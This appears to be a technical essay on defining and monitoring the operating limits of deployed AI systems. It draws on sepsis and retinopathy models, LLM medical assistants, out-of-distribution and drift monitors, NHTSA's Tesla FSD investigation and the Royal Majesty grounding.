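Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version adopted an international clinical definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports, and hospitals could tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The new version beat the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers found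 the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the least sepsis, but 20% of its alarms were right because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% would have been right, and if specificity had been the same everywhere, MetroHealth's alarms would have been the least reliable. The study suggests that the model has more difficulty at hospitals such as Michigan, which take the most complex patients. The prevalence calculation is therefore a first estimate, and a deployer still has to measure the error rates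 on site.

The score threshold cannot simply be copied from another hospital either. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases developed in that gap. The list of conditions should therefore include an available blood count as well as anything about the patients.

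In a silent trial, nobody sees the alerts, so the alerts cannot affect the results. Ideally, both versions would have run silently in this study, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so the researchers measured the new version while it was live. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

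By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Pictures that the test had left out

A silent trial should include the inputs the site actually produces, even the bad ones. Deep learning models can detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such a model on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of which were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

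For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to study a Google system in use. They found that features of the clinics and their surroundings affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. An industry newsletter, *From Proof of Concept to Production*, took the study as evidence that the technology was not yet working well in practice, despite progress in research.

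A model's accuracy on gradable images doesn't measure how often a clinic can produce them. Suppose one patient in five has an unusable photograph. A model that is 95% accurate on the rest gives a correct result to only 76% of the people who came to be screened. The photographs might be unusable because of the camera, the lighting or the time a nurse has for each patient. A developer who tests only on images that have passed a quality check will see none of these problems.

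Patients who get no result from the model also need follow-up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later trial with 7,651 Thai patients, in which the model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients for eye disease, low vision or ungradable images. A clinic planning its own referrals would need to count those caused by poor images separately from those caused by illness. Unlike in a silent trial, patients received the model's results at once, but a retina specialist also read every image as a safeguard. A deployer can use the same arrangement between the silent trial and ordinary use.

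### Users who do not supply the test case

A chatbot's input depends on what its user thinks to type, and a silent trial on prepared cases cannot test that. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK in 2024. Each person received one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

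When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users also failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions they received. The models were sensitive to wording as well. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to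 lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests would not have predicted how well real users did. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. When Bean and colleagues replaced the users with other language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and how well they did on a scenario showed no relation to how hard real people found it.

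Much newer models have replaced all three. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether real users would benefit. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains why the doubt is reasonable. Benchmark cases are already organised, with the relevant facts selected, and the paper calls the difference between such a case and what a patient actually provides the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. Much of the diagnosis happens at that stage, which tests on finished cases leave out. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis after the referral letter and history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

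The procedure therefore has to treat the operator as one of the conditions. Even if a model works for doctors who enter a complete case, its limits are not yet established for patients who type one sentence, and only a trial with real users can establish them directly.

### Proceed, restrict or retrain

The deployer should set the pass mark before the trial starts, because a disappointing figure is easy to excuse afterwards. It should also compare the mark with the highest plausible failure rate. If a factory can tolerate missing 1% of defects, a trial with no misses among 100 defective welds is too small, because the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

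Restricting a system's use makes sense when it fails in a recognisable group of cases. The second sepsis model, for example, probably works better on infections that patients already have on arrival than on those they catch in hospital, so a hospital might use it only in the emergency department. The restriction works only if staff can tell which cases it excludes, and an instruction such as "Do not use on complex patients" would leave each clinician to guess which patients count as complex.

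Retraining is the slowest choice. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that it also means revising the stated domain, which is costly and takes time. The retrained model needs a new trial on cases not used in the retraining. Reusing a model for a different task requires even more. MITRE's *The Cult of AI* warns against applying a good model to a new problem without the right data, equipment, environment, governance and training.

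### General-purpose models

A weld inspector does one task under a handful of physical conditions, but a general-purpose language model can draft a contract, explain a blood test and write software, and no provider can test it for every use. Khlaaf argues that this makes the risk of such a model intractable to evaluate in general. Aviation regulators, for comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles.

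Khlaaf proposes extending the operational design domain to these models and assessing the risks of each intended use separately. The proposed domain has five categories: the application, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the routes by which data enter and leave, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at risk. These give a deployer a good set of questions, but most of the entries are listed without ranges, and the paper leaves the likelihood of each harm for others to determine. Engineers also have no scale for how far one legal question is from another, as they do for how far a part has moved from its usual position.

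The proposals of 2026 do more to broaden the aim than to solve this problem. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues would apply the methods of autonomous driving to all AI applications, though their worked example is the weld inspector. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes that designers write down a field's technical, legal and institutional constraints in a form that an AI system can use. That could help keep a model within its assigned task, but it would not show how often the model gets the task right.

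A deployer can still write a usable statement for one task, because one task is a tiny part of what the model can do. A hospital's might read: "This system summarises English discharge letters of up to three pages for family doctors who also have the original. It was tested on 300 letters from two hospitals and made four serious omissions. It has not been tested on letters about children." Anyone can check whether a letter fits this description. Four serious omissions in 300 letters are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

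### The objection that no list is complete

Developers can list only the conditions they think of. MITRE gives the example of Uber's self-driving car, which could recognise pedestrians in or near a crosswalk but was not programmed to recognise jaywalking. A list of road and weather conditions would have missed that limit. Limits can also depend on combinations of conditions. A system may cope with rain and with darkness but not with both, and ten conditions with three levels each can combine in 59,049 ways. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call validating operational design domains very challenging and an open research question.

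They suggest two partial remedies. One is to notify the operator when the system nears the edge of its domain, though they admit this may be hard to detect. The other is to extend the domain beyond the expected conditions as a safety margin. Both help with conditions already on the list. A weld inspection system tested on parts rotated by up to 40° has a margin if parts never turn by more than 30°, but that margin doesn't protect against an unfamiliar metal.

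People who know the new site can add conditions that the developers missed. A local road-safety officer, for example, could have told them where pedestrians really cross. The silent trial also helps, because it samples the environment without relying on anyone's list. If an unlisted condition affects one case in 100, a trial of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including it, but the chance drops to 3% if the condition affects one case in 10,000.

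A stricter approach is to treat unlisted conditions as outside the system's limits until someone has tested them. This makes more sense for differences that an expert would expect to matter, such as a new scanner or a new group of users, than for every difference. Each new patient or street differs from the tested ones in some way, so applying the rule to all differences would forbid almost any use.

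The objection shows that a completed list does not make a system safe, but it is a weaker argument against writing one. In the hypothetical factory, a ruler would have revealed the 7 mm displacement, and Epic's customers could have asked how the company defined sepsis. Some rare conditions will still be missing from both the list and the trials, and only monitoring during use has a chance of catching them.

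## Detecting in use that the system is outside its limits

An *envelope monitor* is a component that checks during use whether a system is still inside its operating envelope. It usually has to do this before anyone has checked whether the system's answers are right. Engineers can build one in four main ways.

A *rule on measured conditions* compares a reading with a written limit. The hypothetical weld inspector could refuse any part displaced by more than 5 mm, and a driver-assistance system could switch off above a set speed, in heavy rain or outside a mapped area. The rule works as soon as the reading arrives, and an operator can easily understand why it fired. But it covers only conditions that someone listed and that the system can measure. Glare is hard to capture in such a rule because it depends on the sun's height, the car's heading and the wetness of the road. A limit on one of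 these would either miss most glare or rule out a lot of safe driving.

A *sensor health check* looks for faults such as a blocked lens, a frozen image or a missing signal. It is fast, but a clean, working camera pointed into fog may pass because it has no fault. A camera can also pass while taking a sharp picture of something the model handles badly, like the rare European road sign that Hodge and colleagues describe. A second type of sensor helps because a disagreement between camera and radar is a warning even when both seem healthy.

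An *out-of-distribution score* measures how much a single input differs from the training data. It doesn't require a list of conditions, so it can detect something the developers never thought of. It misses inputs that resemble the training data but whose correct answer has changed, as when a medical body changes the criteria for a diagnosis.

A *drift test* compares a batch of recent cases with a reference batch. It can detect a change too slight to show in any one case, but only once the batch is full. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day needs ten days to fill a batch of 200.

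| Monitor | Catches | Misses | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on measured conditions | Listed conditions beyond their limits | Unlisted conditions and many combinations | One reading |
| Sensor health check | Blocked, broken or disconnected sensors | Unfamiliar scenes that a healthy sensor records | Usually one or a few readings |
| Out-of-distribution score | Single inputs unlike the training data | Ordinary-looking inputs that the model gets wrong | One input |
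| Drift test | Gradual or slight changes across many cases | Brief changes and rare single cases | One batch, from minutes to months |

### Measuring how unusual an input is

One widely used out-of-distribution score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Before a neural network chooses an answer, it turns the input into a list of numbers called *features*, written here as *z*. Developers run the training data through the model and calculate the average list, *μ*. They also calculate the covariance matrix, *Σ*, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. The squared distance of a new input is then

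D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here *z* − *μ* is the difference between the new input and the average. The inverse matrix, *Σ*⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in directions where the training data vary more.

Suppose a model has only two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. For an input that is *a* units from the average on one feature and *b* units on the other, the formula becomes

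D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

An input two units above average on both features has a D² of 4.4, but an input two units above on one and two below on the other has a D² of 40. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second combines the features in a way that is very rare in the training data.

To set the alarm threshold, developers calculate D² for normal cases kept out of training and take the 95th percentile. With 2,000 such cases, the threshold is the 1,900th smallest distance. This choice of percentile means about 5% of normal cases will set off the alarm.

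Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested this score on three health models, with the threshold set to pass 95% of normal cases. At several layers of each network, they measured the distance to the nearest class of training examples rather than to one overall average.

| Model | Accuracy on normal data | New data | Accuracy on new data | New data caught |
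|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92% | Photographs of faces | Not applicable | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 92% | Another collection of skin images | 74% | 10% |
| Lung sounds | 79% | Recordings from another stethoscope | 2% | 46% |
| Parkinson's disease | 82% | Healthy people imitating patients' movements | 27% | 98% |

The skin model labelled every face as a vascular lesion, an abnormality of the blood vessels, so a monitor that rejects faces is useful in a phone app. But a hospital that adopts a skin model is more likely to receive slightly different pictures of skin than faces. On such pictures, the model's error rate rose from 8% to 26%, and the monitor flagged only 10% of them, not much more than the 5% of normal images it flagged by mistake. A different score, based on how features correlate with one another, flagged 26% of these images.

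The Parkinson's result shows that a monitor can sometimes catch a realistic shift. The stethoscope result is harder to interpret. Guessing among four types of sound would be right about 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 2% suggests a systematic mismatch in the recordings or their labels.

An alarm can also expose a gap in the training data. Park and colleagues give the example of a skin model trained only on people with pale skin, which might reject a good photograph of darker skin. Asking the patient for another picture would not help because the fault is in the model, so the provider needs to hear about such rejections.

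### What a 5% false-alarm rate means in use

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of cases outside the operating envelope and wrongly flags 5% of those inside it. If 2% of operation is outside the envelope, then out of 1,000 cases:

- 20 are outside, and the monitor flags 19 of them.
- 980 are inside, and the monitor flags 49 of them.

Only 19 of the 68 alarms (28%) are true, for the same reason that alarms are less reliable in a clinic where few patients are ill. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1.9% to make half the alarms true, and to about 0.2% to make nine in ten true. They can do this by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more cases.

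The figures are much worse for a shift that the monitor barely detects. If the 20 outside cases were like Park and colleagues' second collection of skin images, the monitor would catch 2 and miss 18, and about 4% of its alarms would be correct. An operator would also learn almost nothing from the absence of an alarm, because 1.9% of unflagged cases would be outside the envelope, compared with 2% of all cases.

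The number of false alarms per hour also depends on how often the monitor checks. A car that checks its camera image ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 1,800 false alarms. Engineers can reduce the number by requiring several alarms in a row. If the checks were independent, about one in 8,000 sets of three consecutive checks would produce three false alarms. But successive images are nearly identical, so an odd-looking lorry that sets off one alarm will probably set off the next. Waiting longer removes more false alarms, but uses up time the driver may need to react.

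Operators may start to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong, so developers have a good reason to make it less sensitive. But developers may count the false alarms, which users complain about, without counting the misses, which may go unnoticed until an accident.

### Why the model's confidence is a poor monitor

Most classifiers already produce a confidence figure, so it is tempting to skip the separate score and raise an alarm whenever confidence falls below, say, 60%. This often fails because of how a classifier calculates the figure. It gives each possible answer *i* a raw score *sᵢ*, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

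Pr(answer *i*) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A skin model's probabilities must add up to 100%, so unless its developers added a "none of these" answer, it has to divide that 100% among skin conditions even when the picture shows a face.

A model's confidence can also rise as inputs move further from its training data. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) notes that a common type of neural network tends to continue straight-line trends beyond its training data. If the difference between the raw scores for two answers grows along such a line, the model's confidence rises with it. When there are only two possible answers, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

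In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods for improving confidence figures. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably carry over to shifted data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked best. Lehmann and colleagues' experiment with simulated cloud, published in 2026, shows that overconfidence under shift is still a problem.

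Park and colleagues compared the distance with an "energy" score, which combines the raw scores that softmax uses. When both passed 95% of normal cases, the distance caught all of the faces and the energy score caught none. On the second collection of skin images, the energy score caught 14%, slightly more than the distance did. The inventors of the energy score had reported much better results after training the model further, but Park and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted methods that work on existing models.

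TrustMix, the method that Ziomek and colleagues propose, uses the distance to correct the model's confidence. It blends the model's prediction, *p_f*, with a default prediction, *p₀*, that the developer chooses in advance:

p(y|x) = T · p_f(y|x) + (1 − T) · p₀(y|x)

The weight *T* is between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The method uses ordinary cases held back from training, some more unusual than others, to learn how quickly to reduce *T*. It therefore needs no examples of the shift and no retraining of the original model.

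Suppose a hospital model predicts that a very unusual patient will stay for 30 days, give or take one. The default is the average of the model's predictions on its training data, say six days, give or take four. With *T* at 0.5, the blended prediction is 18 days, give or take about 12. The number 18 may be no better than 30, but a clinician can now see that the system does not know. (For classification, TrustMix blends the raw scores instead of the final probabilities.)

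In their own tests on tables, images and text, Ziomek and colleagues report better calibration under shift and competitive performance on normal data. They acknowledge that the method depends on whether the distance indicates when the model will fail. If a shifted skin image had an ordinary distance, *T* would stay high and the misplaced confidence would remain.

### Changes that show only over many cases

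A monitor that examines one case at a time can miss a shift. When the detector of diseased scans moves from the specialist clinic to the screening programme, where far fewer patients are ill, the share of scans it flags falls from 50% to 14%. The drop isn't visible in any single scan, but anyone who counts the flags for a day or two will notice it.

Counting alarms across a batch of images can also make a weak score useful. Park and colleagues' distance score flagged 5% of normal skin images and 10% of those from the second collection, too small a difference to justify rejecting a single image. In a batch of 200, it would flag about 10 images if all were normal and about 20 if all were shifted. A hospital could investigate whenever a batch produced 16 or more alarms. If the images were independent, fewer than 5% of normal batches would reach that number, compared with about 87% of shifted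 batches.

A test like this also raises alarms on harmless shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried to detect only the harmful ones. Their method, CALD, is for models that make predictions from tables such as patient records. It works as follows:

1. Keep a small set of normal cases whose correct answers are known, called the anchor set.
2. Take a batch of other normal cases. Briefly retrain the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the batch while still getting the anchor cases right.
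3. Record the model's error on the anchor set, restore the model, and repeat with many normal batches.
4. Do the same with a batch from actual use. Raise an alarm if the error on the anchor set is lower than for almost all the normal batches.

A low error on the anchor cases is the warning sign. On familiar cases, the model's predictions depend on the same learned patterns as its anchor answers, so forcing it to contradict those predictions makes the anchor answers worse too. On shifted cases, contradicting the predictions interferes less with the anchor answers, so the error stays low. This is partly because the model is less certain about shifted cases, so CALD might be less able to catch a model that stays confident while wrong.

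Nobody needs to know the correct answers for the new batch. The chance of a false alarm is at most *α* + 1/(*K* + 1), where *α* is the chosen alarm rate and *K* is the number of normal batches. With an alarm rate of 5% and 99 normal batches, that chance is at most 6%. This guarantee holds only if the developer fixes the settings in advance.

CALD has no comparable guarantee of catching a realistic shift. Nguyen and colleagues proved that their signal appears when the shift is severe enough, but the condition in the proof did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. In tests across 14 datasets, however, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and had the best balance between catching those and ignoring harmless ones. But they chose one setting for that comparison using data they knew to be shifted. A deployer would not normally have such data, and the false-alarm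 guarantee does not cover a setting chosen this way.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a model designed to adapt to drift by itself. It did not close the accuracy gap and did measurably worse on three of the datasets, so a system that adapts automatically still needs a monitor.

Drift tests that use only inputs and predictions also cannot detect a concept shift in which the correct answer changes while the patients and the predictions stay the same. Detecting it requires later outcomes or a new expert review.

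### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether one widely used envelope monitor works. The monitor is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021, and developed a *degradation detection system* to recognise when the cameras' view had become too poor and to warn the driver. It sent this monitor to new and existing cars as a software update.

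On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million vehicles after reports of four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the cars had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of them struck and killed a pedestrian.

When the evaluation closed on 18 March 2026, the count stood at nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

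Tesla had started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it filed a report on a fatal crash from November 2023. It later estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. By that estimate, the update might not have prevented even those three crashes, and it offered no clear remedy for the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

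The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency's concerns apply to both Tesla's original monitor and the updated version, and it planned to examine six more incidents. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA still describes the defect as alleged.

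The nine crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary bad visibility, but they don't show how often it fails. The count excludes cases where a timely warning prevented a crash. It may also omit some crashes, since Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently.

Tesla's case for cameras dates from its removal of radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be the way to a general solution. In April 2025 Tesla claimed that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. That might answer the concern about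 glare, but it is less clear how it would help when fog or dust stops light from the car ahead from reaching the camera.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them concern the quantities an engineer would need to judge any envelope monitor:

- How long does the system take to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, and how long after that does it alert the driver?
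- Which kinds of poor visibility can it not recognise at all?
- How many true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms did two versions of the monitor produce in testing?
- What has Tesla changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and did those changes increase the number of misses?

NHTSA also asked for the size of the datasets used to train and test the monitor, and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust. This suggests that at least part of the monitor is a trained model. Such a monitor has its own operating limits and can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions it is supposed to detect.

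In the second half of the letter, NHTSA asked about the colour, size, loudness and duration of each driver alert, the confidence threshold that triggers it, and whether drivers can dismiss it. In 2024 Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and take over.

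Other requests concern what drivers believed before any alert appeared. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they had to intervene. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But NHTSA listed public posts in which Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk claimed that it "can operate in all conditions". It asked Tesla whether each claim was accurate and requested any evidence on how well customers understand the system's limits in poor visibility.

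Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the request about reducing false detections because Tesla needed more time to gather the relevant studies. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as ongoing.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users on 21 November 2026. According to the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this version handles speed better in bad weather and monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the higher-speed driving profiles. A car that drives better in fog may still fail to warn its driver when the fog becomes too thick for it to handle, and a less attentive driver would depend more on that warning.

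## Showing the operator the current limits

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces the error to an aerial cable that came apart about an hour after departure, cutting off the GPS receiver's satellite signal. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. The autopilot steered by this estimate for some 34 hours. The estimate did not account for the wind and the sea, which pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile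 every hour.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, then showed "SOL" and "DR" in very small letters on a screen three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. It marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. When the positions became estimates, nothing visibly changed on the console, which still showed the ship on its intended track.

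The officers knew what the letters meant and used the receiver's coordinates to plot the ship's position every hour, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters before the grounding. They had come to rely instead on an autopilot alarm that had sounded during earlier GPS failures. The alarm went off if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed however far the ship had drifted. Loran-C, a second radio-navigation system, gave the correct position where the ship grounded. The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two systems and sounded an alarm when they differed.

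A better display alone might not have been enough. The second officer did nothing when lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the shipping lane, and later blue and white water ahead. He also told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not. The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on the automation among the probable causes, along with poor training and poor design. But it also found that an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it would have alerted the officers to the fault shortly after they left Bermuda, more than a day before those lapses.

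### Five ways to show a limit

Designers can choose among five main kinds of display. The table gives an invented message of each kind for the *Royal Majesty*.

| Display | Possible message | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "Without satellites, this receiver estimates position and ignores wind and current." | Needs no monitor | Looks the same whether or not the limit matters now |
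| Warning on the individual case | "No satellite signal since 12:52. Check Loran-C." | Appears when the operator needs it | Depends on a monitor that can miss cases or raise false alarms |
| Confidence figure | "Chance that this position is within 200 metres: 5%." | Lets the operator compare cases | Can be wrong in just the conditions that matter |
| Continuous display of margin | A circle around the ship that grows by half a mile an hour | Shows a limit approaching | Needs a limit that someone can measure |
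| Explanation of the output | "Position calculated from compass and speed only." | Lets an expert judge whether the method suits the conditions | Takes time and knowledge to use |

A ship or hospital can use several of these together. How well each one works depends partly on what the operator would do without it.

### Standing notices

A notice about a system's limits matters most when the system is worse than its operators expect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was telling the truth. Those who relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing it was poor did worse than they could have done alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers told them how effective the AI was. A good adviser helped people whether or not they knew its quality. An operator whose system has just moved to a harder environment is in much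 the same position as the participants who didn't know their adviser was poor. The deployer can correct her expectations only if someone has measured the system's accuracy in the new environment.

The wording of a notice can matter too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify images of tissue for a fictitious disease. An AI advised them on the first 60 images, and they then classified another 25 alone. The AI always erred in the same direction, and anyone who applied the criteria could notice the errors. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, some people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some read neither. Emphasising the errors did more to stop people following wrong advice than emphasising the accuracy, and it also made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when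 they later worked alone. Kim and Song, whom Vicente and Matute cite, found no such difference in earlier experiments, so the effect may depend on the task.

In the third experiment, which had 243 participants, people who had the AI's help and a good notice warning of its errors still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI throughout. Participants could do the task well unaided, so the AI could add little besides errors. A deployer who finds a system performing this badly at a new site should switch it off, because a notice will not fix the system.

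Telling operators how accurate a system is can also make them more likely to follow it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 people judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most of them saw the prediction of a model that was right 80% of the time. Telling people this figure raised the odds that they followed the model by about 31%, compared with showing the prediction alone. It barely changed their scores, which averaged 79.6% with the figure and 79.0% without it.

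Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether ordinary users judge a system better after learning its specific weaknesses. They recruited 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the result. Before the task, one group saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

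The examples made almost no difference. Compared with no examples, the warning about distorted pictures affected people's ratings of individual cases, but not consistently across the measures. The set of 15 cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's measured performance, while the briefing added about 3%. Part of that 31% would appear even if nobody noticed how accurate the AI was. If everyone trusts the AI at 70%, people whose cases it got 70% right will look well calibrated and people whose cases it got 50% right will not. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

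The participants in this study never learned which lesions were melanomas, so they had little chance to connect the briefing with the AI's errors. They also rated the AI's answers instead of making a diagnosis. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a notice would affect a clinician who sees outcomes, but good evidence that a paragraph of limitations during setup does not make a lay user well calibrated.

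### Warnings on the individual case

The main weakness of a standing notice is that the operator must work out when it applies. A warning on a specific case avoids this problem, which DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues studied in *Warnings and Endorsements*. Their participants could adjust an AI's numerical predictions, which needed larger corrections in cases outside the AI's training data than in cases resembling it.

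Suppose a model overestimates how long ordinary patients will stay in hospital by two days, and unusual patients by ten. A nurse who sees only ordinary patients can learn to subtract two days. If she sees both groups and subtracts six days from every prediction, she will be off by four days each time. Participants who saw a mixture of cases made this kind of mistake, and their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one type.

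In a second experiment, a warning that a case was unusual reduced this distance by 35% on average. An "endorsement", a message that the case was like the training data, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. That is close to the reduction of about 53% expected if the messages worked independently, so their effects seem largely separate. The warning encourages a large correction where the model is weak, and the endorsement discourages an unnecessary one where it is strong. In a third experiment, the messages also helped with cases only slightly outside the training range.

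These messages depended on whether a case's listed features were unusual, which is easy to establish for a table of numbers but much harder for images. Endorsements are especially risky when a monitor misses unusual cases. If a display had endorsed everything that Park and colleagues' distance score did not flag, clinicians would have seen 90% of the second collection of skin images labeled as familiar to the model, although the model was wrong on about a quarter of the collection. With such a monitor, designers should show only the warnings, if anything.

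### Confidence figures

In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people with no AI got 78.0% of the 40 judgements right, and those who saw only the model's predictions got 79.0%. Adding the model's confidence raised this to 82.5%, slightly better than the model's own 80%. Another group saw how often the model was right about similar people, as estimated by a second, simpler model trained on the first one's mistakes. They averaged 81.5%. Both groups did significantly better than people working alone, but their accuracy did not reliably differ from each other's.

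The researchers arranged for half of the model's errors to come with a suitably low confidence figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw no figure, those who saw one followed the model less on the low-confidence errors and more on the high-confidence ones. The overall gain therefore depended on how many errors had low confidence. Under a shift like the thick cloud in Lehmann and colleagues' study, where many errors carried high confidence, the same display could easily lower people's scores.

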